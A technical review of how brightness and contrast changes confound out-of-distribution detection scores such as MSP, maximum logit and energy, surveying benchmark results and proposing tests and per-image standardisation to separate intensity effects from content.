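The maximum logit beats MSP by 3.3 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats MSP by as much as a point. Part of the lead on OpenImage-O may therefore come from differences in appearance between the collections. It may also come from the classes, since ImageNet-OOD contains no organisms and its classes may be harder to detect.

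The remaining 0.7 points come from familiar photographs that the network misclassifies, which the maximum logit ranks higher than MSP does. This helps if the aim is to find new classes but hurts if the aim is to catch errors. The two methods rank the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, so the gain doesn't come from better detection of unfamiliar objects.

In the last column, all five scores tend to rank a painting of a known class below an ordinary photograph of an unknown class, which shows how much appearance can matter. MSP is close to chance, and the others are clearly worse. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also grouped images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separately trained network. At equal distances, ImageNet-R images were still easier to detect with the energy score than images of new classes. But paintings differ from photographs in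 texture, outline and colour, so these results don't isolate the effect of brightness or contrast.

Their test on untrained networks comes closer. A network with random weights has learned nothing that would make one image more familiar than another, so a detector should have an AUROC of 50%. On five randomly initialised ResNet-50 networks, however, the detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones as familiar. Blurring lowers the variance of pixel values and noise raises it, so a score that grew with the strength of the input would produce this pattern. The same pattern would also appear if the score responded to fine texture.

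On ImageNet-OOD, the untrained networks stayed near 50%, while the trained ones reached about 80% with MSP and the maximum logit. This is fairly good evidence that both scores respond to content, because an untrained network would probably have detected some of the difference if ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet were separated by simple brightness or contrast. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training could make a network sensitive to a small difference that random weights average out.

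### Weak features and simple images

In a network without additive constants, lowering contrast weakens every feature in proportion. Images with little detail may also weaken the features, regardless of their content. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this. Its score, FeatureNorm, measures how strongly an image activates one block (a group of layers) of a convolutional network. To compute it, they set negative activations to zero, take the length of each channel's activation map, and average over the channels. Images with low scores are suspected to be OOD.

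On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm detected the house numbers of SVHN with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 92.2% for MSP. On the scenes of Places365, its AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 88.4% for MSP. Yu and colleagues explain the difference by image complexity, roughly how much detail an image contains. They cite earlier work that ranks SVHN as less complex than CIFAR-10 and Places365 as about as complex as CIFAR-10. A house number on a plain wall activates few filters, so its norm is low for a reason that has little to do with its class.

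FeatureNorm reached an AUROC of 95.3% on the resized version of LSUN, another collection of scenes, even though these images have more detail than CIFAR-10. If complexity were the whole explanation, the LSUN images should look more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC should be below 50%. In the shallow blocks, which respond mainly to edges, the LSUN images do have larger norms than CIFAR-10 images, but in deeper blocks, which respond to larger patterns, their norms are smaller. SVHN images, which are simpler, have small norms in every block except the last. Simple images are therefore easy to detect throughout most of the network, while detecting complex images depends on the deeper blocks. On VGG-11, a shallower network, AUROC against the same LSUN images dropped to 83.1%.

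The procedure Yu and colleagues use to choose the block also provides a useful control, although they did not design it as one. They cut each training image into a 3 by 3 grid, shuffle the pieces, and pick the block where the norm of the original is largest relative to that of the shuffled version. Shuffling changes neither the mean nor the variance of the pixel values, so if the norm falls, it must depend on how the pixels are arranged. The fall could be due to the loss of the object or to the artificial edges between pieces.

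Complexity and contrast are also different quantities. An image that is black on the left and white on the right has the highest possible contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but it has only one edge and compresses to a very small file. Fine grey noise can have low contrast and high complexity. SVHN might be easy to detect because of its contrast or its complexity, and complexity rankings alone are not enough to determine which.

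### An artefact's colour and brightness

Comparisons between whole datasets always leave several differences uncontrolled. Anthony and colleagues changed only the colour or brightness of one unfamiliar object in a picture. They compared 40 detection methods, mostly on photographs of skin lesions in which the unfamiliar object was a colour chart or an ink mark. They called a mark "similar" if its colour was close to the average lesion colour, a reddish brown, and "dissimilar" if it was, for example, green or black.

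Most methods had more trouble detecting the dissimilar marks than the similar ones, although one might expect the opposite. This is called the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of basketball players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

Across the two real sets of skin photographs, methods that use the network's hidden layers had an AUROC on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar marks than for similar ones. For methods based on the output or the last layer of features, which include MSP, the drop was 1.5 points. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that confidence scores are more robust, because the AUROC of a detector near chance has little room to fall. On similar-coloured charts, the 13 confidence-based methods had AUROCs between 51% and 76%, while the best hidden-layer method reached 97%. The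 maximum logit was not tested.

The researchers reported MSP separately on photographs of manufactured parts with ink on them. On pills, its AUROC was 78.5% for similar colours and 78.3% for dissimilar ones. On metal nuts, it was 58.8% and 45.3% respectively. The gap on metal nuts is large but rests on only 16 unfamiliar images.

Red ink and black ink might appear on different kinds of lesion, which would be another confound. To rule this out, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, turning the reddish ones black and the others the colour of a lesion. They added a constant to each colour channel within the chart, which is an intensity offset applied to part of the image and leaves the chart's texture and pixel variance unchanged. Most methods still did worse when the chart's colour was unlike the lesion's. Only one of the 40 methods, which reconstructs the image with a diffusion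 model, showed no drop on any of the three skin tests.

Another experiment varied brightness directly. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and then added a square covering 1% of the image. AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell by 6.3% on average as the square went from very bright to very dark. They then darkened the heart in all the images and trained new networks. For these networks, AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square went from very dark to very bright.

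The reversal is hard to explain with a fixed rule such as "darker means less familiar". The result depended on how bright the square was relative to the object the network had learned to recognize. The experiment shows that intensity affects detection, but it tested a hidden-layer method with a local patch, so it is weak evidence of how MSP or the maximum logit responds when lighting changes across the whole image.

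The likely mechanism also applies mainly to hidden-layer methods. Familiar skin photographs vary a lot in colour, so some directions in feature space have high variance. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along those directions, and the differences between similar and dissimilar marks tended to lie along them (a rank correlation of 0.47). An unusual colour can therefore change the features a lot but the score only slightly. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods.

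### Generative models can fail in the opposite direction

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and assigns each new image a likelihood, which can be used to measure how familiar the image is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that this measure can fail badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (Huang, Dai et al., 2019) summarises the result: two common types of model, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. According to the original analysis, this tends to happen when the unfamiliar images have a lower variance than the training images.

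A model with a single pixel is enough to see how. Suppose it has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean m and variance v, the average log-likelihood is

−½ log(2π) − (v + m²)/2

With m = 0, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for data with the training variance of 1 and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25. The lower-variance data lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest, so they get a higher likelihood than the training data. Moving the data away from the training mean lowers their likelihood.

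Huang and colleagues saw a similar tendency in another type of generative model, which gave higher likelihoods to images with dull backgrounds than to high-contrast ones. They also made a low-variance test set by multiplying the pixel values of face photographs by 0.8, reducing the variance to 64% of the original.

Lowering an image's contrast therefore tends to raise its likelihood under a generative model, but it lowers the MSP of a classifier without additive constants, and also the maximum logit if that is positive. A result about likelihoods therefore doesn't necessarily hold for classifier confidence. Both kinds of score can vary with the spread of pixel values for reasons unrelated to content.

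Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, dispute how far variance explains the generative result and argue that complexity is the underlying cause. They also object that the earlier analysis assumed that two components of the likelihood stay about the same across datasets, when they differ considerably. To test their view, they made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels or more complex by adding noise, and measured complexity by compressed file size. In all five models they examined, simpler images landed closer to the centre of the model's internal distribution, where the density is highest.

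Averaging neighbouring pixels lowers their variance, and adding noise raises it. Unless the experimenter restores the original variance afterwards, the experiment changes content and variance together, so either could explain the result.

### Digits and Omniglot

A score far worse than chance can be a sign of the confound, as in the 24% example. Raina and Schmah (2025) report an extreme case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained LeNet-5 on very few MNIST digits and used other collections as unfamiliar images, including Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

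They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which learns a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value. For the Bayesian network, they drew 500 sets of weights, averaged the resulting logits, and took the largest average. They also tested two other scores on the ordinary network. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, and a nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's logits lie from those of training images. The table gives AUROCs in per cent against Omniglot:

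| Training digits | Maximum logit | Softmax entropy | Nearest neighbour | Bayesian maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.60 | 14.52 | 99.13 | 99.94 |
| 1,000 | 28.44 | 85.81 | 99.96 | 99.97 |
| 5,000 | 59.17 | 71.69 | 98.57 | 99.99 |

With 500 digits, the Omniglot character had a higher maximum logit than the digit in about 94% of pairs. The network separated the two sets almost perfectly, as the nearest-neighbour score shows, but the maximum logit usually ranked them in the wrong order.

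Brightness could explain Raina and Schmah's Omniglot result, but the result isn't evidence of an intensity effect because they don't state whether the characters were dark on light or light on dark, or how they normalised the pixel values. MNIST digits are white on black. If the Omniglot characters were dark on white, most of each image would be at the maximum pixel value, unlike the images a network trained on digits would have seen. Reversing an image replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, which leaves the variance unchanged but would turn a mean of 0.13, typical of a digit, into 0.87.

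Other explanations are at least as plausible. The ordinary network classified only 84.2% of digits correctly, compared with 92.6% for the Bayesian one. Its maximum logit was also close to chance on clothing (53.0%) and printed letters (44.3%), so it was a poor detector in general. With 1,000 digits, softmax entropy worked well but the maximum logit still failed. This might mean that Omniglot characters raised the logits of all classes together, which the softmax cancels. Either a change in brightness or unfamiliar strokes could cause such a rise.

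The Bayesian result shows that whatever Omniglot images have in common does not fool every network. It doesn't identify the cause, because the two networks differ in several ways. One score comes from a single network and the other from an average over 500, and according to the paper's supplement, the Bayesian version uses a smoother activation function than ReLU.

The table also needs some caution. For the Bayesian maximum logit with 500 digits, it lists an AUROC of 99.94% and a false-alarm rate of 2.80% on digits when the detector catches 95% of Omniglot characters, but these can't both come from the same set of scores. At every false-alarm rate below 2.80%, the detector misses at least 5% of the characters, which limits AUROC to 100 − 2.80 × 0.05, or 99.86%. The table also repeats a pair of values for two different scores at different training sizes, which may be a copying error. The 5.60%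 is probably real, since softmax entropy on the same network is also far below 50% and the maximum logit improves steadily with more digits, but the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The cheapest test is to run a detector that knows nothing about content. For each image, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the pixel values, and measure how unusual they are compared with held-out familiar images:

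D = ((μ − μ₀)/s_μ)² + ((σ − σ₀)/s_σ)²

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the averages over the familiar images, and s_μ and s_σ are the corresponding spreads. A colour image needs one pair of terms per channel. The detector flags an image if D is large.

The raw mean and standard deviation are also worth testing as scores, because D treats high and low values alike. In the example with average contrasts of 0.25 and 0.20, contrast alone has an AUROC of 76%, while the σ term of D has 64%. If half of the unfamiliar images instead had an average contrast of 0.15 and the other half 0.35, the AUROC would be 50% for contrast alone and 86% for the σ term.

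If all these simple detectors score near 50%, a difference in mean or variance is unlikely to explain a classifier's success on that benchmark. If one of them does nearly as well as the classifier, the benchmark can't show that the classifier recognises unfamiliar content, but this doesn't prove that the classifier uses intensity. An untrained copy of the same network is a useful addition because it also responds to edges and texture.

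To estimate how much intensity contributes, the evaluator can pair each unfamiliar image with a familiar one that has nearly the same pixel mean and standard deviation, and count how often the familiar image scores higher. In the earlier example, where the score was the sum of content and contrast, the contrast terms cancel within each pair. The familiar image then scores higher in 76% of pairs, whether the unfamiliar set has low or high contrast, which is the same rate the content term achieves alone. Matching only the averages of the two sets would give 69%.

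Pairing leaves the images unaltered, but it discards those without a partner, which may be unrepresentative. The alternative is to give every image the same statistics, for instance with

x′ = 0.5 + 0.2 (x − μ)/σ

which sets the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.2. This keeps all the images but clips any pixel more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. It also changes the familiar images, so a drop in AUROC might only mean that the network handles altered photographs badly. Neither method matches edges, texture or complexity.

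Matching can't establish cause either, because low contrast may accompany certain content, such as fog or open water, and matching then removes some of the content difference too. A sweep over a and b avoids this by comparing each image x with altered versions of itself, recording the score of ax + b for each setting. Three series are enough to separate the main effects: an offset alone (a = 1), a contrast change (b = (1 − a)μ) and dimming (b = 0).

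Evaluators should run the sweep on both familiar and unfamiliar images, since either may cross the threshold. Changing only the unfamiliar images shows how much a benchmark result depends on their intensity. For the pure contrast detector, multiplying the unfamiliar images' contrast by 1.25 raises their average contrast from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers AUROC from 76% to 50%. A score that depended only on content would not change, as long as the adjustment didn't clip or blur anything important.

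A simpler first check for Omniglot is the mean pixel value of each set, which would show whether the characters were dark on white. If they were, inverting their intensities and rerunning the same trained network would show how much of the 5.6% came from polarity. If they were already white on black, the sweep over a and b would be the next step.

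## Whether a dimmed or low-contrast familiar image is flagged

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a strongly altered picture of a known class, such as a dog photographed at dusk or through a fogged lens when the classifier was trained on dogs. Some label such a picture OOD and count the flag as correct, while others label it ID and count the flag as a false alarm.

The choice of label can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose detectors A and B both give four normal photographs of familiar objects scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and two photographs of new objects scores of 0.60 and 0.50. They disagree only about two low-contrast photographs of familiar objects, which A scores at 0.40 and 0.30 and B at 0.88 and 0.82. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent:

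| Detector | Low-contrast images count as OOD | Low-contrast images count as ID |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 / 0 | 67 / 100 |
| B | 81 / 50 | 100 / 0 |

A is perfect under one convention and accepts every new object under the other. B does much better when the low-contrast images count as in-distribution.

AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so there is a simple formula for the last column. If a share w of the familiar images are unaltered, then

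AUROC = w × AUROC(unaltered against new) + (1 − w) × AUROC(altered against new)

For detector A, this is 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 0%, or 67%.

### Counting altered images as unfamiliar

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider a familiar image OOD if its lighting changes strongly. Their detector adds a decoder network to an already trained classifier. The decoder takes the classifier's last-layer features and predicted class, and produces a heatmap the size of the image.

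The decoder learns to produce a blank heatmap for familiar images. To create targets for unfamiliar ones, Hornauer and Belagiannis took 10,000 pictures from a large collection of tiny photographs. They matched each picture to the training image of the predicted class with the most similar features, and used the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two as the target. The detector flags an image if its heatmap has a high average value. The difference between two pictures includes their difference in brightness, so the targets depend partly on intensity.

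To test the effect of light, Hornauer and Belagiannis altered a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images (2,000 pictures) and labelled them OOD. The classifier was a ResNet-18. The results, in per cent, were:

| Brightness factor | AUROC | FPR95 | Contrast factor | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56.61 | 88.55 | 0.5 | 58.81 | 88.55 |
| 1.75 | 62.25 | 81.65 | 0.4 | 65.97 | 80.25 |
| 2.0 | 68.45 | 73.50 | 0.3 | 76.92 | 63.80 |
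| 2.25 | 73.75 | 65.90 | 0.2 | 92.17 | 30.50 |
| 2.5 | 78.26 | 58.15 | 0.1 | 98.62 | 1.45 |

The experiment included brightened and lower-contrast images but no darkened ones. It tested only the paper's own heatmap detector, so there are no figures for MSP or the maximum logit. The methods can be compared only on ordinary unfamiliar datasets. Across six of these, with the same kind of classifier, the heatmap detector averaged an AUROC of 96.5% and an FPR95 of 15.4%, compared with 91.7% and 38.0% for the energy score and 90.7% and 55.2% for MSP.

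The lighting results look very different if the altered images count as in-distribution (ID). With a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered images, the detector flags 98.55% of images at a contrast factor of 0.1, even though they show known classes. It flags only about 85% of SVHN house numbers, which come from a different dataset. Milder changes matter much less. At a contrast factor of 0.5 or a brightness factor of 1.5, the detector flags 11.45% of the altered images, compared with 5% of unaltered ones.

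Hornauer and Belagiannis justify the OOD label by saying that the relevant features are no longer recognisable. This is easier to defend for brightening than for low contrast. A brightness factor normally multiplies the pixel values, so a factor of 2.5 turns the four pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The last three are now the same white, and no later processing can separate them. A contrast factor of 0.1 turns the same pixels into 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. These are still distinct, and stretching the contrast tenfold would restore the originals, apart from rounding, which would leave about 26 of the 256 levels per channel in an ordinary image file. Yet the detector is much better at flagging the low-contrast images, so its score doesn't simply measure how much content the alteration destroyed.

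The score may be closer to a measure of what the classifier can still recognise. Geng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network lost nearly all its accuracy when they multiplied its input by 0.1. For a normally exposed photograph, this is close to reducing the contrast to a tenth. If the CIFAR-10 network reacted similarly, it misclassified most of the lowest-contrast images, and flagging them was useful.

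But then the label depends on the network as well as the image. Geng and colleagues' networks without biases kept exactly the same accuracy at every factor, so the flat horse would be OOD for one network and ID for another. A benchmark that labels altered images by whether they are recognisable should measure the classifier's accuracy on them. Hornauer and Belagiannis do not report this accuracy.

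### Counting shifted images as familiar

Full-spectrum evaluation uses the opposite convention. It adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the normal familiar images and asks the detector to accept both. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report such results using OpenOOD, a widely used collection of benchmarks and trained networks. The networks are a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 classes. The figures are AUROCs in per cent:

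| Unfamiliar images | ImageNet-200, MSP | ImageNet-200, maximum logit | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 50.9 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| NINCO | 57.8 | 54.4 | 64.9 | 61.4 |
| iNaturalist | 70.4 | 67.9 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Textures | 65.1 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 73.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 62.8 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| Average | 61.4 | 59.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 |

SSB-Hard and NINCO contain classes closer in meaning to the familiar ones, and both scores are near chance on SSB-Hard. MSP does slightly better than the maximum logit on average, mostly because of these two datasets. This fits the earlier comparison of paintings of known classes with photographs of new ones, where both scores were below chance and the maximum logit was lower.

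The energy score's average AUROC on ImageNet-200 drops from 87.5% in the standard test, where all the familiar images are normal, to 59.0% in the full-spectrum test, which also includes shifted ones. On ImageNet, it drops from 84.0% to 66.7%. By the formula above, the AUROC for the shifted familiar images alone must be even lower than the full-spectrum figure. If they made up half of the familiar ImageNet images, for example, their AUROC would be about 49%, no better than guessing.

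Little of this drop can be attributed to lighting. The shifted images in OpenOOD v1.5 come from ImageNet-R (paintings and cartoons), ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set) and ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted photographs).

Guglielmo and Masana's own method gives some idea of whether weak features are the cause. It sorts an image's last-layer activations by size, then replaces the largest with the average largest activation of familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same feature norm, and only the order of its features can differ. If the gap between the two tests came mainly from shifted images having weaker features overall, this should remove most of it.

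Replacing the activations only slightly narrows the gap between the energy score's standard and full-spectrum results. On ImageNet, the full-spectrum result rises to 70.3%, but the standard result also rises, to 86.6%, so the gap shrinks from 17.4 points to 16.3. On ImageNet-200, it shrinks from 28.6 points to 25.9. The shifts in these datasets seem to change which features respond as well as how strongly they respond. A loss of contrast alone might have a different effect.

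### When every familiar image is shifted

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report a harder test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. The familiar images show 314 ImageNet classes and come only from shifted collections: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong). The unfamiliar images are ordinary photographs of the other 686 ImageNet classes.

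The maximum logit had an AUROC of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 87.1%. Maximum concept matching, the CLIP version of MSP, did slightly better, with 66.3% and 80.0%. On the usual ImageNet test, where the unfamiliar images are scenes, textures and wildlife, the same network had an AUROC of 84.6% with the maximum logit and 90.2% with maximum concept matching.

The unfamiliar images also changed between the two tests, so the difference in results doesn't isolate the effect of covariate shift. Telling one set of ImageNet classes from another is harder than telling them from scenes or textures. The test also reverses the usual dataset confound, because all the familiar images look unusual and all the unfamiliar ones look normal. This pushes any score that is higher for typical-looking images below 50%. The result is a useful warning about drawings and unusual photographs, but it can't show how many dimmed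 photographs a maximum-logit detector would reject.

Liu and colleagues' own detector did best, with an AUROC of 79.6% without additional labels for unfamiliar objects. It divides an object into parts, such as a cup's handle and body, and checks both the parts and their arrangement. They suggest the arrangement is less sensitive to changes in appearance.

The maximum logit can perform better under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues also tested ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds. They used either ObjectNet or ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 104 classes as the familiar images, with the same four unfamiliar datasets. Switching from ImageNet to ObjectNet raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 81.3% to 92.8% but lowered that of maximum concept matching from 93.6% to 89.3%.

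One possible reason is that ObjectNet pictures are more similar to all the class names. That would raise the maximum logit, but the softmax would cancel a shared increase. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, a shift can move the two scores in opposite directions, so a result for one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

### Corrupting both sets

In real use, a change of weather or light usually affects unknown objects as well as known ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, therefore applied the same corruption to both sets. They used 15 types of corruption from a standard suite, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at the highest severity. The ImageNet classifier was a RegNet, a convolutional network. The CIFAR-100 classifier was a WideResNet trained with AugMix, a method that alters training images to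 make a network more robust. The figures are average AUROCs in per cent over five unfamiliar datasets:

| Familiar images | Score | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | Maximum logit | 86.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 75.3 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit | 77.1 | 64.2 |

The scores lose 11 to 14 points, even though the corruption no longer distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. If a corruption had multiplied every image's logits by the same factor, the maximum logit's AUROC would not have changed. The corruptions must therefore have affected some images more than others, or hidden some of the images' content.

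The features still contained information that helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues averaged the features of each group and scored each image by its position relative to the two averages. This worked very well even on corrupted images when they used the true labels to calculate the averages. Their practical method estimates the averages from unlabelled images as they arrive, and it reached an AUROC of 89.1% on corrupted ImageNet. So a large part of the loss comes from how MSP and the maximum logit use the features. However, in the main tests, half of each incoming batch was unfamiliar and every image in it had the same corruption, which made the averages easier to estimate than they would be in most applications.

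### Results for light alone

Brightness and contrast are only two of the 15 corruptions, so an average over all of them is very weak evidence about the effect of light. Corruption lowered MSP's AUROC on ImageNet by 14.1 points on average. That drop could include a fall to chance on both brightness and contrast, which would account for only 4.9 of the 14.1 points. It is also compatible with no effect from either, if the other 13 corruptions lowered AUROC by 16.3 points on average. The suite's brightness corruption also makes images lighter, so even a separate result for it would not show whether dimmed images are flagged.

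Guglielmo and Masana report one effect specific to contrast, but it concerns classification accuracy. They replaced the sorted activations throughout the network as well as in the last layer, and tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy improved strongly on some corruptions, including low contrast, but fell on others. Because restoring the activations' usual sizes helped, the result suggests that low contrast causes errors partly by changing the strength of activations inside the network. It doesn't show whether the images would also pass a familiarity test.

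ImageNet-ES is closer to real changes of light because it contains ImageNet pictures captured again with a real camera under different room lighting and camera settings. A shorter exposure collects less light from the same scene, which roughly scales the intensity before the camera processes the signal. The camera then adds noise and applies a tone curve, so the final pixel values don't follow ax + b exactly. Testing MSP and the maximum logit separately for each setting would show whether results from software dimming also hold for camera images.

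For contrast, a rough prediction is possible from Guglielmo and Masana's energy scores for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Familiar images had an average energy of 9.09 with a standard deviation of 1.51, and CIFAR-100 images had an average of 6.37 with a standard deviation of 1.83. For a confident prediction, the energy is nearly equal to the maximum logit. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed and that the network has no additive constants. Halving the contrast of a normally exposed image would then roughly halve its score, to an average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.76. The same calculation as for the pure contrast detector earlier gives these AUROCs:

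| Images that should score higher | Images that should score lower | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, normal contrast | CIFAR-100, normal contrast | 87% |
| Familiar, normal contrast | Familiar, half contrast | 99.6% |
| Familiar, half contrast | CIFAR-100, normal contrast | 18% |

A paper would report nearly perfect detection if it labelled the half-contrast images as OOD, but if it labelled them as ID, it would find that they usually score as less familiar than images of new classes. The threshold that accepts 95% of normal familiar images would be about 6.6, and an average familiar image would be flagged once its contrast dropped to about 73% of the original.

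The real effect is probably smaller, because a ResNet-18 has batch normalisation and so isn't homogeneous. With the same type of network, Hornauer and Belagiannis's detector had an AUROC of only 58.8% at half contrast. But that detector rescales the features to between 0 and 1, which may hide an overall weakening of the features that would lower the maximum logit. The simplest way to settle this would be to run MSP and the maximum logit on the same altered images and on darkened ones.

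### Training on outliers

Detectors can also become more sensitive to shifted images through training. Outlier exposure shows the classifier a large set of unfamiliar pictures and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. The training loss is

L = CE(p(x_in), y) + λ CE(p(x_out), uniform)

where CE is cross-entropy, p gives the softmax probabilities, x_in is a familiar image with label y, and x_out is an outlier. The number λ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the ideal MSP for an outlier is 0.1.

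Li and colleagues found that networks given such training were better at detecting most new classes but lost some accuracy under covariate shift. This may be because some outliers share features with shifted familiar images. If many outliers are dull or blurred, the network may learn to be unsure about dull or blurred images in general, including one of a dog in fog, even though dogs are a familiar class.

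Accuracy fell on shifted images, so the training must have changed which class had the largest logit for some of them. Lower confidence alone would not explain the drop, because MSP can fall while the predicted class stays the same. A developer who tested only clean images and new classes would see the improvement but miss the drop in accuracy.

Methods that leave the classifier alone avoid this problem. Hornauer and Belagiannis's decoder also trains on outliers, but the classifier is fixed, so its predictions can't get worse. Guglielmo and Masana found that methods that edit only the last layer's activations barely changed accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Such a detector can still reject too many shifted images, but the operator can adjust its threshold without affecting the classifier.

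### Three different alarms

Much of the disagreement over labels comes from asking one score to do three jobs. An operator may want to know that an object belongs to no known class, that the classifier's answer is probably wrong, or that conditions have changed since training. The correct alarms differ:

| Image | New class | Likely error | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in normal light, classified as a dog | No | No | No |
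| Dog in dim light, classified as a dog | No | No | Yes |
| Dog in dim light, classified as a cat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown animal in normal light | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unknown animal in dim light | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An unknown animal always counts as an error because the classifier has no correct answer to give. Full-spectrum evaluation tests whether a detector flags new classes. Hornauer and Belagiannis's lighting experiment roughly tests whether a detector flags changed conditions, although they justify it by saying that features become unrecognisable, which is a reason to expect errors.

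MSP is the more natural score for likely errors, but dimming can distort it. In a network without additive constants, none of the extra alarms reflects a new error, because the predicted class stays the same. In an ordinary network, some of them are justified. To find out how many, an evaluator could separate the altered images the classifier still gets right from those it gets wrong and report the share flagged in each group, which a single AUROC for all altered images does not show.

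The distinction also affects the number of alarms. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures in a day, ten of which show new objects, and a faulty exposure setting brightens them all by a factor of 2.5. If the detector behaves as Hornauer and Belagiannis's did at that factor, it flags about 414 of the 990 familiar pictures (42%). Even if it also catches all ten new objects, a person has to look through 424 pictures to find them, so a single message about the exposure would be more useful.

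That message can be produced without a classifier's confidence. Suppose the average pixel value varies between normal pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, and dimmer light lowers it by 0.05. For a single picture, this drop is only half a standard deviation and easy to miss. The average over 100 independent pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so the same drop is five standard deviations and very easy to detect. A change in the subjects, such as snow covering the ground, could also move this average, so the operator would still have to find the cause. If brightness is monitored separately, the new-class score can be judged on whether it identifies new classes, including in poor light.

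## Ways to make the prediction or the score ignore intensity

Changing an image's intensity can alter the predicted class, the familiarity score, or both, and a method that protects one often does not protect the other. The important differences between methods are therefore which of the two they hold fixed, and whether this is mathematically guaranteed or holds only to the extent that the network has learned it in training.

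### Standardising each image

The simplest way to fix both is to standardise each image by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ before the network receives it:

x̃ = (x − μ)/σ

Suppose the light changes every pixel value to x′ = ax + b with a > 0. The new mean is aμ + b and the new standard deviation is aσ, so

x̃′ = (ax + b − (aμ + b))/(aσ) = a(x − μ)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ = x̃

Both a and b cancel. The pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do the halved pixels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The network receives the same input in both cases, so its features, its logits and every score computed from them are also the same, whatever biases or normalisation layers it has. A negative a would flip the sign of x̃, so the method requires a > 0 and doesn't undo image inversion.

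For colour images, normalising with one mean and one standard deviation pooled over all three channels removes a change that affects the channels equally. Using separate statistics for each channel also removes the colour cast of a lamp, but loses the information that a picture is mostly red. Pooled normalisation has to come before the usual dataset standardisation, because standardisation turns dimming into a different shift in each channel, which a single mean can't cancel.

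Software usually adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, and its placement matters. With σ + ε and ε = 0.00001, an image dimmed until its standard deviation σ is only 0.002 comes out 0.5% too weak. With √(σ² + ε), the form that batch normalisation uses, the same image is 47% too weak, so the result is no longer invariant to intensity. An image of one uniform colour has σ = 0 and becomes all zeros, so the network receives the same input for a covered lens and a white wall. A separate check on σ would catch both.

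The statistics describe the whole picture, so they also depend on the background. If a dog moves from in front of a plain wall to in front of a black and white one, and σ doubles, the dog's contrast in x̃ halves. Standardisation therefore removes the effect of global intensity changes but introduces a smaller effect from the background. It also can't correct a shadow that covers half the picture, because no single a and b describe that change. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has learned from images that differ in exposure, so it may lose accuracy until it is retrained on standardised ones.

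### Putting the intensity back

*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* uses the same standardisation but reverses it at the output. If g is any network that turns an image into another image, the wrapped version is

f(x) = σ g(x̃) + μ

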